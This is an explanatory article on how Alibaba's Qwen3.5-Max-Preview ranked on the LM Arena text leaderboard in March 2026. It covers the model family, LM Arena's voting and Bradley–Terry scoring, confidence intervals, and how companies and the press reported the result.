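# Qwen3.5-Max-Preview on the LM Arena leaderboard, March 2026

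## Alibaba's Qwen models and the LM Arena leaderboard

Qwen3.5-Max-Preview is a large language model from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. It entered the text leaderboard of LM Arena on 19 March 2026, according to the site's *Leaderboard Changelog*. LM Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by the votes of users, who compare answers without knowing which models wrote them. The next day, Alibaba Cloud reported a score of 1464 and said the result had moved Qwen into the top five companies worldwide and to first place in China. Alibaba had not yet released the model.

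### The Qwen family and its names

A large language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), which lets it answer a question one token at a time. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, and developers usually measure a model's size by how many parameters it has.

Qwen is a family of such models. Alibaba is best known for e-commerce, and the Qwen team works in its cloud computing and AI arm, Alibaba Cloud. The team releases new models every few weeks, and their names mostly consist of the generation (2.5, 3, 3.5 and so on) followed by either a tier or a size.

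Max is the top Qwen tier, Plus is below it, and Flash is a lighter and faster tier. In early 2025, Alibaba presented Qwen 2.5-Max as a competitor to DeepSeek, Zhou reported in *Alibaba launches new AI model that it says outperforms DeepSeek* for the South China Morning Post, which Alibaba owns. Qwen3-Max-Thinking followed a year later. Song called it the flagship reasoning model of the series in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance*. "Thinking" means that the model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

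Models that the public can download usually have a size in their names instead. "Qwen3.5-397B-A17B", for example, has 397 billion parameters in total, of which 17 billion are active for any one token. Some names also end in a date, such as "qwen3.7-max-20260517", which LM Arena listed in May 2026.

"Preview" marks a version that Alibaba releases before it considers the model finished. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-Max preview with a million-token context window* (2026) describes a similar early release of the next generation's flagship in November. A preview does not always lead to a finished model with the same number. LM Arena's changelog lists no "qwen3.5-max" up to late October 2026, and the next Max model it lists, on 30 April, is "qwen3.6-max-preview".

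### The Qwen3.5 series

Alibaba (2026) announced the first Qwen3.5 model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on 16 February, about a month before the Max preview appeared, and promised more in the following weeks. By the time of the LM Arena announcement, Alibaba counted eight models, ranging from 0.8 billion to 397 billion parameters. LM Arena had already added the 397-billion-parameter model to its leaderboard for questions about images on 20 February, and models with 122, 35 and 27 billion parameters to its text and coding leaderboards on 3 March.

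All eight models have open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run them on their own machines. According to Qwen (2026), the licence is Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, modification and redistribution on light conditions such as keeping the copyright notices. The models are not fully open, because Alibaba has not released the training data. *Qwen3.5* (Willison, 2026) puts the download of the largest model at 807 gigabytes, which is about the size of 397 billion parameters at two bytes each and far more than a home computer can hold in memory. By the same arithmetic, the smallest model needs under two gigabytes.

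The gap between 397 billion and 17 billion comes from the model's mixture-of-experts design. Most of the parameters are in small sub-networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them at a time. SemiAnalysis counted 512 experts in each of the model's 60 layers, based on the published files. For every token, a routing step in each layer selects ten of the 512, and the layer always uses an eleventh as well. The model uses about 4 percent of its parameters for each token, so it needs much less computation than its total size suggests, though it still has to hold all 397 billion in memory.

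Qwen3.5 also reduces the work needed to process long texts. In the standard design, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. In 45 of its 60 layers, Qwen3.5 instead uses Gated Delta Networks, a method that carries forward a summary of fixed size. *Qwen3.5*, Alibaba Cloud's release post, reports that the 397-billion-parameter model generates text 8.6 times as fast as the older Qwen3-Max at a length of about 32,000 tokens, and 19 times as fast at about 256,000. The model takes in text, images and video, writes text, and covers 201 languages and dialects, up from 119 in the previous generation.

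Alibaba was less specific about training. In its release post, it attributes most of the gains over Qwen3 from the later stages of training to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good result. The team widened the range of tasks and made them harder, and says it did so without tuning for particular tests. SemiAnalysis notes that Alibaba has not published a formal technical report on the series.

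Alibaba's press release and the LM Arena announcement use "Qwen3.5-Plus" as another name for the 397-billion-parameter model. In the release post, however, Qwen3.5-Plus is the version that Alibaba runs on its own servers and sells access to. It has built-in tools and a default context window of one million tokens, compared with 262,144 for the downloadable model. Willison accordingly counted two releases in February, one open and one proprietary. Both seem to use the same underlying network, so a result for one is good but not perfect evidence about the other.

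### What Alibaba disclosed about the Max preview

Almost no such information is available for Qwen3.5-Max-Preview. In its announcement, Alibaba calls the model "the preview of our next-generation flagship model", gives its score and several ranks, and then discusses the eight open models. The announcement includes no parameter count, training details or price. Nor does Alibaba say there where else the model is available, or whether the version on LM Arena reasons at length before answering, as the 397-billion-parameter model does by default.

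Any parameter count given for Qwen3.5-Max-Preview is a guess. Qwen3-Max has more than a trillion parameters, and a successor in the same tier might well have as many. But Alibaba says that the new generation's 397-billion-parameter model matches Qwen3-Max, so a better Max model need not be bigger.

Alibaba also kept the weights closed, in line with its practice for the Max tier. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the later Qwen3.7-Max as proprietary, and EconoTimes' *Alibaba Says Qwen4-Max Outscored Claude and Kimi in Coding Tests* (2026) reports the same of Qwen4-Max. People outside Alibaba could download the 397-billion-parameter model and rerun tests to check claims about it, but they couldn't do this with the Max preview, so the LM Arena votes were the main public evidence about it in March.

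### LM Arena: from student project to company

LM Arena went online in April 2023 under the name Chatbot Arena. LMArena later described its creators as "a handful of PhD students and undergrads" at the University of California, Berkeley. McKay writes in *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* that it began in the university's Sky Computing Lab. The students belonged to LMSYS, a research collective whose other projects included Vicuna, an early open chatbot, and SGLang, a program for running language models efficiently.

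Chatbot Arena left the LMSYS collective in September 2024 and moved to its own address, lmarena.ai. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) said it was time for the site "to graduate and stand on its own". LMSYS planned to remain a close partner and go back to incubating new projects. In April 2025 the site's team announced that they were starting a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., which would do business as LMArena. They promised to keep the leaderboard neutral and open to everyone, and admitted that they had not fully worked out a business model.

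The site last changed its name, from LM Arena to Arena, on 28 January 2026, seven weeks before Qwen3.5-Max-Preview arrived. By then it also compared image and video generators, and Arena said it had outgrown the "LM", short for "language model". Many people still use the older name, as does Alibaba.

Alibaba's announcement was out of date on a more substantial point, describing LM Arena as "maintained by LMSYS, an open-source research organization". The leaderboard separated from LMSYS in September 2024, and by March 2026 a company with outside investors had been running it for most of the time since. Alibaba also described the voters as developers, although the site is open to anyone.

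The company raised $100 million in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the venture firm Felicis and the University of California's investment arm led the January round. The company makes its money by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and the laboratories that build the models. By late June these sales were running at $100 million a year, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026). The company raised a further $200 million in the autumn at a valuation of $3.1 billion, as HedgeCo.Net reported in *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

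Use of the site has also grown. The company reported 5 million monthly users when it changed its name in January. A few months later, Arena (2026) claimed more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes since the site began. Those votes cover everything the site compares, including images and videos, so only some of them apply to the text leaderboard.

### How a user casts a vote

The votes come from what the site calls battles. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* and Arena's *FAQ* describe the procedure, which takes a minute or two:

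1. The user opens a chat and types a prompt. It can be anything: a sum, a request for a poem, a piece of broken code. The site supplies no questions of its own.
2. The site picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names.
3. The user may go on with follow-up prompts, which the same two models answer, or may vote at once.
4. The user votes for the better answer. Arena also allows for a tie, or for the verdict that neither answer is good enough, and nobody has to vote at all.
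5. The site reveals the two names. If the user carries on in the same chat, it draws a new pair of models for the next answer.

The order of the last two steps makes the vote blind. Voters who admire or distrust Qwen cannot act on that opinion without first guessing which answer is Qwen's. An answer sometimes reveals which model wrote it, for instance by naming the model's maker, and the company filters for such leaks before it counts the votes. Some models in battles carry code names because developers also use the site to test unreleased versions.

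LM Arena measures which answers people prefer on the questions they choose to ask. It has no answer key, and its unpaid voters judge by their own standards. A user who asks for a proof may check every line or simply prefer the proof that reads better, and both votes count the same.

The site has two other chat modes, and for most of its history neither affected the rankings. In side-by-side mode the user chooses both models by name, so the votes are not blind and the company leaves them out of the leaderboard. In direct mode the user chats with one chosen model, so there is no second response to compare in a vote.

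In March 2026, the month Qwen3.5-Max-Preview appeared, LM Arena started turning a tenth of direct chats into battles between two randomly drawn models. It first collected these votes as an experiment, so they did not count towards the score that Alibaba announced. On 12 May it began counting new votes of this kind and said it would gradually add those from March to May. These battles start partway through a conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer, harder and more often about coding. LM Arena warned that models active in those months might gain votes retroactively and that their scores might shift slightly.

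## What the leaderboard showed in March 2026

In the days after 19 March, reports ranked Qwen3.5-Max-Preview anywhere from first to 15th. Most of these ranks were correct, but they differed because some people counted models and others counted companies, and because LM Arena publishes separate rankings for particular kinds of prompt, such as mathematics.

LM Arena recalculates its leaderboard as votes come in, so the record for March consists of copies that people made at the time. The most complete is CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena*, which has the scores, intervals and vote counts of the top 30 models. It gives only the month, but the copy must date from between 19 March, when the Qwen model joined, and 31 March, when LM Arena added another version of Grok 4.20. That version ranked ninth a week later but is missing from the copy. AI Info Trend's *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026?* lists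 the same scores for the top five models, and its exact vote counts round to CodeSOTA's. CodeSOTA's commentary is less accurate than its table. For example, it credits Anthropic and Google with eight of the top ten places, but the table gives them six.

The table below goes down to 26th place, where Alibaba's next-best model stood.

| Place | Model | Company | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
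| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking | Anthropic | 1502±6 | 12,000 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 1501±6 | 13,000 |
| 3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | 1493±6 | 15,000 |
| 4 | Grok 4.20 Beta1 | xAI | 1492±7 | 7,400 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 1486±4 | 42,000 |
| 6 | GPT-5.4-High | OpenAI | 1485±9 | 5,000 |
| 7 | GPT-5.2 Chat | OpenAI | 1482±6 | 10,000 |
| 8 | Grok 4.20 Beta Reasoning | xAI | 1481±9 | 4,500 |
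| 9 | Gemini 3 Flash | Google | 1475±4 | 31,000 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking | Anthropic | 1474±4 | 37,000 |
| 11 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | xAI | 1472±4 | 44,000 |
| 12 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 1469±4 | 42,000 |
| 13 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 1465±6 | 9,800 |
| 14 | Qwen3.5-Max-Preview | Alibaba | 1464±9 | 4,300 |
| 15 | GPT-5.3 Chat | OpenAI | 1464±7 | 8,900 |
| 16 | Gemini 3 Flash (minimal thinking) | Google | 1463±4 | 27,000 |
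| 17 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1463±8 | 5,000 |
| 18 | Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview | ByteDance | 1462±6 | 11,000 |
| 19 | Grok 4.1 | xAI | 1461±4 | 48,000 |
| 20 | GPT-5.1-High | OpenAI | 1455±4 | 41,000 |
| 21 | GLM-5 | Zhipu | 1455±6 | 11,000 |
| 22 | Kimi K2.5 Thinking | Moonshot | 1453±5 | 16,000 |
| 23 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1453±3 | 54,000 |
| 24 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | Anthropic | 1453±3 | 56,000 |
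| 25 | Ernie 5.0 | Baidu | 1452±5 | 19,000 |
| 26 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | Alibaba | 1452±6 | 10,000 |

The figure after each ± is the uncertainty from the limited number of votes. "High" in an OpenAI model's name means it ran on a high reasoning setting, so it did more intermediate work before answering.

### 15th among models

Most accounts place Qwen3.5-Max-Preview 15th, but CodeSOTA places it 14th. The accounts differ because Qwen's model and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Chat both had a rounded score of 1464, so their order depends on decimals that the table omits and could easily change from one day to the next. In *What Is Qwen 3.5-Max?*, an article for CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models, Anna (2026) reported 15th place and a score of 1464±9 on 22 March. She said LM Arena had marked the score as preliminary, its label for scores based on votes from before a model's public release.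 Arena's own monthly summary, *March 2026* (2026), also ranks the model 15th. *ArenaAI global ranking of top 40 AI language models* (2026), a copy of the leaderboard by the Japanese bank MUFG, still had it 15th on 8 April, but by then Zhipu's new GLM-5.1 ranked one place higher and had taken the lead among Chinese models.

A few points can change a model's place in this part of the leaderboard. Qwen's model was three points ahead of Grok 4.1 in 19th place. Five more points would have put it level with Claude Opus 4.5 in 12th, and five fewer would have dropped it to 19th. Both scores are within its interval of ±9.

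The gap to the top was larger. Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking led with 1502, 38 points more than Qwen's model. On LM Arena's scale, that lead means winning about 55 of every 100 battles between the two, excluding ties. A user who compared them on a few questions could therefore easily have preferred Qwen's model.

LM Arena also ranks different versions and reasoning settings of the same model separately, so Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.20 each take up two of the 13 places above Qwen's model. If each counted once, Qwen's model would be 11th.

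### Fifth among companies

LM Arena also ranks companies by their strongest model, according to GMT8 Press' *Ali (09988) Qwen3.5-Max-Preview stunning debut, topping the LM Arena China charts*. Readers can reproduce this order from the model table by skipping every model whose maker has already appeared. Anthropic comes first, Google second (with the model in third place), xAI third and OpenAI fourth (with the model in sixth place). The next seven models all come from these four companies, and the one after them is Alibaba's, which puts Alibaba fifth.

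The 13 models above Qwen's break down as follows:

- Anthropic had five: Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, each with and without thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- Google had three: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also had three: two versions of Grok 4.20, and Grok 4.1 Thinking.
- OpenAI had two: GPT-5.4-High and GPT-5.2 Chat.

GPT-5.3 Chat is tied with Qwen's model. Alibaba is fifth even if GPT-5.3 Chat is listed first, because OpenAI already has two other models above Qwen's.

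Four more Chinese companies followed directly behind. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was sixth with 1462, and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was seventh with 1455. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, was eighth with 1453, and Baidu, best known for its search engine, was ninth with 1452. Deep News' *Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Max-Preview Tops LMArena Ranking, Surpassing GPT-4 and Claude-4*, a short item of 20 March, names the same five Chinese companies in the top ten. GMT8 Press names them too, but it calls Zhipu "Knowledge Atlas", the company's English name on the stock exchange, and Moonshot "Dark Matter of the Moon", a mistranslation of a Chinese name that refers to the moon's dark side.

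Four American companies led the ranking, followed by five Chinese companies with scores close together. Alibaba, first in the Chinese group, was 21 points behind fourth-placed OpenAI, 12 ahead of ninth-placed Baidu, and two ahead of ByteDance. A two-point lead is far too small to establish that Alibaba had a better model than ByteDance, given intervals of ±9 and ±6.

Still, the preview moved Alibaba up three or four places. Without it, the company's best model in the table would have been Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, whose score of 1452 was level with that of Baidu's best. Alibaba would have been eighth or ninth in the world, behind ByteDance, Zhipu and Moonshot and tied with Baidu for last among the five Chinese companies. The preview scored 12 points higher, and Alibaba Cloud described the resulting rise by writing that Qwen had "surged" into the top five.

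Timing also helped Alibaba, whose entry was the newest of the five. According to Arena's changelog, Baidu's Ernie 5.0 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 Thinking joined the text leaderboard in January, and Zhipu's GLM-5 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview joined in mid-February. Alibaba's Chinese rival DeepSeek had no model in the top 30 and had not added a new one to the leaderboard since December 2025.

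I think people were right to report both rankings, because they measure different things. The company ranking is a reasonable guide to who can build a strong model. It counts each company only once, so Anthropic's five entries pushed Alibaba down one place there, but pushed Qwen's model down five places in the model ranking. The model ranking is more relevant to someone choosing a model to use, because every one of those 13 alternatives counts.

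### Sixth without style control

Alibaba Cloud reported that the model itself ranked much higher worldwide on the leaderboard without style control, where it was sixth and again first among Chinese models. The main leaderboard applies style control, which adjusts for the effect of an answer's length and formatting on votes.

Alibaba Cloud said the ranking without style control evaluates "raw model quality independent of response style". This is backwards, because without style control a model's score still includes any advantage it gets from longer answers, headings or lists. Qwen's model was 15th in the ranking with style control, which tries to separate quality from style.

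A difference of nine places suggests that voters liked the length or appearance of Qwen's answers as well as their content. The size of the effect in points is harder to judge from ranks alone, because several other models may have dropped at the same time, and scores in this part of the table are so close that a few points can move a model many places.

### Expert prompts, English and mathematics

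Alibaba and LM Arena both report that the model ranked tenth on expert prompts. LM Arena introduced this ranking in November 2025 to compare models on the hardest questions users ask, which it identifies by how specific they are and how much reasoning they need. Only 5.5 percent of prompts qualify. If Qwen's model received the usual mix of prompts, about 240 of its 4,300 votes counted towards this rank, so it is much less certain than its overall rank.

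Arena's summary for March lists three models in tenth place on expert prompts: Qwen3.5-Max-Preview, Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini High. The Xiaomi and OpenAI models joined the text leaderboard on 20 and 26 March, respectively. Arena either recorded the ranks on different days or counted models with similar scores as tied. In either case, another Chinese developer's model very soon held the same rank as Qwen's, so GMT8 Press's claim that the preview was first in China on expert prompts may have been true for only a day or so.

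The model ranked tenth on English prompts, with a score of 1481±13, according to Anna. LM Arena computes scores separately for each category, so they are comparable only within a category, and the 17-point difference doesn't measure a gain from answering in English. The higher rank does mean that fewer models were ahead of it on English prompts.

Alibaba Cloud reported that the model ranked fifth in the world in mathematics, but Arena's monthly summary listed it as third. Neither source gives a basis for its figure.

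The ranking may have changed between the two reports. Alibaba Cloud published its figure on 20 March. The monthly summary covers a model that joined on 26 March and mentions a 31 March deadline that was still open, so it must date from the last days of the month. New models entering the leaderboard could only have pushed Qwen's model down, so to move up it would have had to overtake two existing ones. That is quite plausible, because only some of its 4,300 votes concerned mathematics, and with so few votes a score can still move by several points in a week.

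They may also have used different lists. LM Arena has a long-standing mathematics category, and in November 2025 it added a second one, called "Mathematical", in a set of rankings by occupation. A model could be third in one and fifth in the other. But Alibaba was choosing ranks to advertise, so it would presumably have chosen third place if it had seen that rank on either list.

A mistake is also possible, because the monthly summary ranks Grok 4.20 Beta Reasoning seventh on the text leaderboard in one entry and 11th in another. I suspect the ranking changed, but there is little evidence for that. "In the top five for mathematics" is a safe description because it is true on either figure.

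All of these category ranks are better than 15th, partly because of selection. LM Arena ranks models in eight occupational fields, including law and medicine, and also in coding, hard prompts and individual languages. A model in the middle of the top 30 will nearly always rank higher in some of these categories than it does overall. Sometimes the model is really better at that kind of task, which seems likely for Qwen in mathematics because both figures are so far above 15th. But each category also has fewer votes, so chance alone will produce some flattering ranks, and a company can announce those and leave out the rest.

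### How companies and the press reported the result

Alibaba Cloud led its announcement with the score and the company ranking, and did not mention in the text that the model was 15th on the main leaderboard. The ranks it reported were plausible, but a reader who saw "1464" followed by "top five" could easily think the model was fifth.

Some coverage in the financial press made that mistake more likely. GMT8 Press wrote that the score marked China's entry into the top five of a global competition between models, although fifth place was Alibaba's rank as a company. It also said that the model had broken "the record for domestic models". The model was the highest-scoring Chinese model in the March table, by two points, but this does not establish a record over time, because LM Arena recalculates all scores as models and votes come in, so scores from different months are not directly comparable.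 The article also repeated a rumour that a finished Qwen3.5-Max would follow soon, which was wrong, judging by the leaderboard.

Deep News had the least accurate headline, because Qwen3.5-Max-Preview ranked first among the Chinese models on LM Arena, not overall. The article correctly put Alibaba among the top five companies, but it also left out the model's 15th place.

The second half of that headline, about surpassing GPT-4 and Claude-4, is also strange. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so beating it three years later would hardly be news. "Claude-4" could mean any model from Claude Opus 4.1, which was 17 points behind Qwen's, to Claude Opus 4.6, which was first. The headline probably left out part of each version number, since other reports claimed wins over GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5. Those more specific claims are each partly right.

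GPT-5.4's position relative to Qwen's model depended on its reasoning setting. The standard version scored 1463, one point below Qwen's model and effectively tied with it, while GPT-5.4-High scored 1485 and was clearly ahead. Among OpenAI's other models, GPT-5.2 Chat was 18 points above Qwen's model, GPT-5.3 Chat was level with it, and GPT-5.1-High was nine points below.

Qwen's model scored between two Claude 4.5 models. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's flagship of that generation, was five points above it, or ten with thinking switched on. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model, was 11 points below Qwen's with thinking on or off. By March, Anthropic had already replaced both with newer models, which also scored above Qwen's, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 was ahead by only one point.

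Deep News also reported that Qwen's model beat Grok-4. The model scored three points above the standard Grok 4.1, eight points below Grok 4.1 Thinking, and 17 and 28 points below the two versions of Grok 4.20. In all three families, it beat at least one version, as reported, but not the strongest.

The leaderboard better supports the claims about Chinese rivals. Deep News wrote that the model had outperformed Doubao 2.0, GLM-5 and Kimi 2.5, and it led them by two, nine and 11 points respectively. (Doubao is ByteDance's brand in China, and LM Arena lists Doubao 2.0 as Dola-Seed-2.0.)

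Anna's article for CometAPI contradicts its own headline, which has the model jumping "to Fifth Place in Global Ranking". She warns readers to treat the fifth place with care, and explains that the model has a solid rank below the top on the text leaderboard, while Alibaba does better in the company ranking. This is a good summary, and more accurate than the headline. Other parts of the article are unreliable. She dates the model's launch to February, when Alibaba released the open 397-billion-parameter model, and she lists results on mathematics, science and coding tests that aren't in Alibaba's announcement of the preview.

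A few outlets, using the same leaderboard as the others, reported in their headlines both that Alibaba's model led the Chinese field and that it trailed its American rivals.

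## How votes become a score

Each vote compares only two models, so LM Arena has to combine many votes into one score per model. Its first scores, published in the launch post *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng and colleagues, 2023), were Elo ratings, which come from chess. After each game, points move from the loser to the winner, and more points move when the result is a surprise. Elo ratings depend partly on the order of the games, because recent ones count most. This suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a given version of a language model normally stays the same.

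In December 2023 the site switched to the Bradley–Terry model, which uses all the votes at once and ignores their order. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), which announced the change, reported more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals. Many still call the scores Elo, including CodeSOTA.

### The chance that one model beats another

The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a single number for its strength. It assumes that the chance of a win depends only on the difference between the two competitors' numbers. On LM Arena's scale, with R standing for a model's Arena score, the formula is:

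```
P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))
```

If the scores are equal, the power of ten is 1 and each model has a 50 percent chance. If A is 400 points ahead, its chance is 10/11, or about 91 percent, which means odds of ten to one. A lead of 100 points gives 64 percent, and a lead of 200 gives 76 percent.

In March, Qwen3.5-Max-Preview had 1464 points, 38 fewer than the leader, Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking, which had 1502. Qwen's chance of winning a battle against the leader was therefore 1/(1 + 10^(38/400)), or about 45 percent. Against Zhipu's GLM-5, which had 1455 points, 9 fewer than Qwen, its chance was about 51 percent. The leader would beat the model in 26th place, 50 points below it, in only about 57 percent of battles.

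These percentages are averages over everything users ask. A single number per model can't show that one model is better at mathematics and another at poetry. It also can't represent cases where A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Re-analyses of the votes have examined how reliable the resulting ranks are.

### Fitting the scores to the votes

LM Arena estimates the strengths by maximum likelihood, which means it finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Suppose models A and B meet 100 times and A wins 60. This result is most likely if A has a 60 percent chance of winning each battle. It is about seven times as likely at 60 percent as at 50 percent. A 60 percent chance corresponds to a lead of 70 points, which is the estimate.

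With many models, a computer has to adjust all the scores together. For every battle, it takes the logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the actual result. It adds up these logarithms and changes the scores until the total is as high as possible. Statisticians call this calculation logistic regression.

In its basic form, the method gives each model the score at which the formula predicts exactly as many wins as the model got. Suppose a new model plays 100 battles against a model at 1500 and 100 against a model at 1450, and wins 90 of the 200. If those two scores stay fixed, the new model gets about 1440, because the formula then predicts 41 wins against the stronger opponent and 49 against the weaker one. Its score would be the same however the 90 wins were split between the two opponents. The score does depend on the opponents' strength, which changes how many wins the formula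 predicts. If all 200 battles had been against the model at 1500, the same 90 wins would give the new model about 1465.

The basic formula does not account for ties. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen et al., 2025) reports that LM Arena counts each decisive vote twice and each tie as one win and one loss, so a tie is worth half a win to each side. Qwen's 45 percent against the leader includes these half-wins. If a fifth of the battles between the two models ended in ties, Qwen's model would win about 35 of every 100, tie 20 and lose 45, which is about 44 percent of the decisive battles.

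Counting ties this way is simple, but it loses information about which models tend to tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-based Chatbots*, a 2025 paper from the machine-learning conference ICLR, proposes a separate model for ties and reports a significantly better fit to the votes.

The last step converts the strengths to the familiar scale. Arena describes this as multiplying by 400 and adding 1000, to bring the numbers into the range of chess ratings, and calls it "a purely cosmetic transformation". Huang and colleagues give the same conversion. Both leave out a factor needed to reproduce the scores. They write the win probability using powers of e (about 2.718) instead of 10, so multiplying the strengths by 400 would make a 400-point lead mean odds of only 2.7 to one. For that lead to mean odds of ten to one, the multiplier has to be 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10,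 or about 174.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 points to every model's score would not change its predictions. Huang and colleagues report that LM Arena set the level of the scale by assigning 1114 points to Mixtral-8x7B, an older open model from the French company Mistral. The score of 1464 is therefore relative to other models' scores, not out of a maximum.

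### Which votes count, and how much

Before the fit, LM Arena removes some votes. In July 2025, it described a stronger filter for duplicate prompts, which keeps a stock question that thousands of people paste in from counting thousands of times. The filter counts how often each distinct prompt appears, treats the most frequent 0.5 percent as overrepresented, and keeps only a limited number of battles for each. This removes about 10 percent of all votes.

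LM Arena discards conversations in which users ask directly who made the model, since the answers can reveal its identity. A language model now labels these prompts, which Arena says account for less than 4 percent of votes. In its early years, the site instead searched for the names of models and companies, according to its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024).

In September 2025 LM Arena also began removing votes from people with statistically anomalous voting patterns, who seemed to be choosing arbitrarily. Chiang and colleagues had tested a method for finding such people. It measures how unusual each vote is compared with earlier votes on the same two models and combines these measurements into a running total. It checks the total at five random points in the user's first 100 votes, so that a manipulator cannot plan around the checks, and flags the user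 as anomalous if the total is too high to be plausibly due to chance.

Chiang and colleagues tried this on 25 ordinary users and 25 anomalous ones, such as people who had typed "hi" a hundred times. The stricter of two settings caught 13 of the anomalous users and wrongly flagged one ordinary user. The filter LM Arena introduced in 2025 may work differently, but if it performs similarly, it removes much of the careless voting, though far from all of it.

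The remaining votes do not all have the same weight. Some pairs of models are compared far more often than others, partly because new models have had less time to receive votes and withdrawn models no longer receive any. LM Arena has also chosen some pairings deliberately. Chiang and colleagues designed a rule that favours the pairs where another vote would reduce the uncertainty most. In their simulation, the rule needed 16,400 votes to reach a level of precision in the scores that random pairing reached with 17,200.

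Uneven pairing can distort scores because the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe voters perfectly. A model may do unusually badly against one particular rival, and if the two meet often, that weakness lowers its score too much. LM Arena therefore weights each battle in inverse proportion to how often that pair meets. If one pair meets twice as often as another, each of its battles counts half as much. The improved version of this scheme dates from July 2025. Arena warned that it would widen the intervals and produce more ties in the ranking, because a few heavily weighted battles can now move a score further.

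### The interval around a score

The ±9 after Qwen's 1464 is a 95 percent confidence interval. If LM Arena repeatedly collected new sets of votes from the same kinds of users asking the same kinds of questions, about 95 percent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the score that unlimited votes would give. The interval accounts only for random variation from having a limited number of votes, not for changes in who votes or mistakes in the filters and corrections.

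Until July 2025, LM Arena calculated these intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly drew a random set of votes from the real ones, with repeats allowed, refitted all the scores to each set and measured how much each score varied. It then switched to a direct formula, which it reported gave nearly the same intervals in a fraction of the computing time. CodeSOTA's description of the March 2026 leaderboard still mentions 1,000 rounds of the old method.

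The formula starts from how sharply the likelihood falls as a score moves away from the best fit. A steep fall means that the votes determine the score precisely. The formula then adjusts for how much individual votes differ in their effect on the score. Chiang and colleagues recommended a version of it, known as the sandwich estimator, in 2024. Its main advantage is that in large samples it remains valid even if the Bradley–Terry model is only approximately right. In their tests on simulated votes with known true scores, the intervals contained those scores about as often as they should.

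When a model faces opponents of similar strength whose scores are well established, its margin is roughly 680 divided by the square root of its number of votes. This gives about ±10 for Qwen's 4,300 votes and about ±6 for Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking's 12,000. The published margins were ±9 and ±6, and ties explain why a margin can be slightly smaller than this estimate. The agreement also supports the ten-to-one scale, because multiplying by 400, as in the formulas printed by Arena and by Huang and colleagues, would give Qwen's model a margin of more than ±20.

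Because the margin shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, halving it takes four times as many votes. In practice it can take even more. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the leaderboard from the Chinese technology site IT之家, shows that Claude Opus 4.6 Thinking had 67,203 votes and a margin of ±4 by August. The simple rule gives a margin of less than ±3. The weights on battles and the uncertainty in the opponents' scores probably account for some of the difference.

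LMArena has published its ranking code as a package called Arena-Rank, so outsiders can check how the score is calculated. But the company releases only a fraction of its data, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, so nobody else can recompute Qwen's score of 1464 from the complete votes.

### Was Qwen's model really the best in China?

The next Chinese model in March was ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview, with 1462±6 against Qwen's 1464±9. To judge the lead, one needs the uncertainty of the difference. Adding the margins to get 15 would be too pessimistic, because it is unlikely that one score is far too high while the other is far too low. For two independent estimates, the correct margin is the square root of the sum of the squares:

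```
√(9² + 6²) = √117 ≈ 10.8
```

Qwen's lead was thus 2±11 points, and the plausible range runs from about nine points behind ByteDance to 13 ahead. Going by these numbers alone, the chance that Qwen's model was truly stronger is about 64 percent. The same calculation for the best model of each of the other Chinese companies in the March table gives mixed results:

| Rival | Qwen's lead | Margin of the lead | Does the lead exceed the margin? |
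|---|---|---|---|
| Dola-Seed-2.0-Preview (ByteDance) | 2 | ±10.8 | No |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu) | 9 | ±10.8 | No, but close |
| Kimi K2.5 Thinking (Moonshot) | 11 | ±10.3 | Barely |
| Ernie 5.0 (Baidu) | 12 | ±10.3 | Narrowly |

The leads over Moonshot and Baidu are weaker evidence than they look. Rounding in the published scores could alone account for the margin over Moonshot. Qwen's model was also singled out as the leader because it had the highest of five uncertain scores, and the highest score is more likely than the others to be too high by chance.

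By the square-root rule, each model would need about 170,000 to 200,000 votes to settle a two-point lead, far more than LM Arena usually collects. The highest count in CodeSOTA's March copy was 103,000, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been on the site much longer.

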